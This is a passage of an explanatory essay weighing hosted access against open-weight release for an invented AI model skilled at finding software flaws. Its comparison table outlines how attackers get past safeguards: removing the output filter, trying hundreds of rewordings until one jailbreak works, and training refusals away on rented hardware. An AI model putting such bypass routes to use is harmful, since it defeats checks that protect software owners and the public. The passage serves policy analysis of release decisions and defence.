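The hardest argument to settle is that comparable models are already available. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If that holds, withholding a frontier model delays attackers by about half a year, which helps little unless defenders use the time to fix their software.

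The argument also works better for one developer than for all of them together. Each can truthfully say that its release changes little because similar models are already available, but those models are available only because other developers chose to release them. The argument is a good reason to release a model only if that model is no more capable than those people can already download.

### One model, offered in two ways

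Take an invented model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its developer has trained it to refuse to write attacks, added a filter that checks its answers, and left most material on industrial control systems out of its training data. The developer could sell access to the model or publish the weights:

| Event | Service | Download |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for a working attack | The model refuses, and the filter checks anything that slips through | The model refuses, but the attacker has left out the filter |
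| They try 500 rewordings | The developer can notice and close the account | Nobody else sees the attempts |
| One wording works and spreads online | The developer can block it for every user | It keeps working on every copy that nobody has updated |
| They try to train the refusals away | Possible only if the developer sells fine-tuning | Possible on rented computers, with no one watching |
| They ask about industrial control systems | The model knows little, unless they supply documents | The same, until they train it on the subject |

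Only the last defence still mostly works after someone downloads the weights, and only for a while. Making the refusals harder to bypass with clever prompts would help the hosted service much more than the released model.

Now suppose a bank wants to use the model to check the bank's code, which it isn't allowed to send to another company. It can do this by downloading the model, and because it controls its copy, it can put a filter and logs between the model and its staff. But it has to set these up itself, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns companies that build on gpt-oss.

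If the stripped model is no better at attacks than models already online in a worst-case test, withholding the weights would inconvenience the bank and barely hinder an attacker. If it is clearly better, the developer should not release the weights, but could offer the bank a copy hosted on isolated computers if the bank's rules allow it. The bank would lose some independence, but the developer could still shut the model off.
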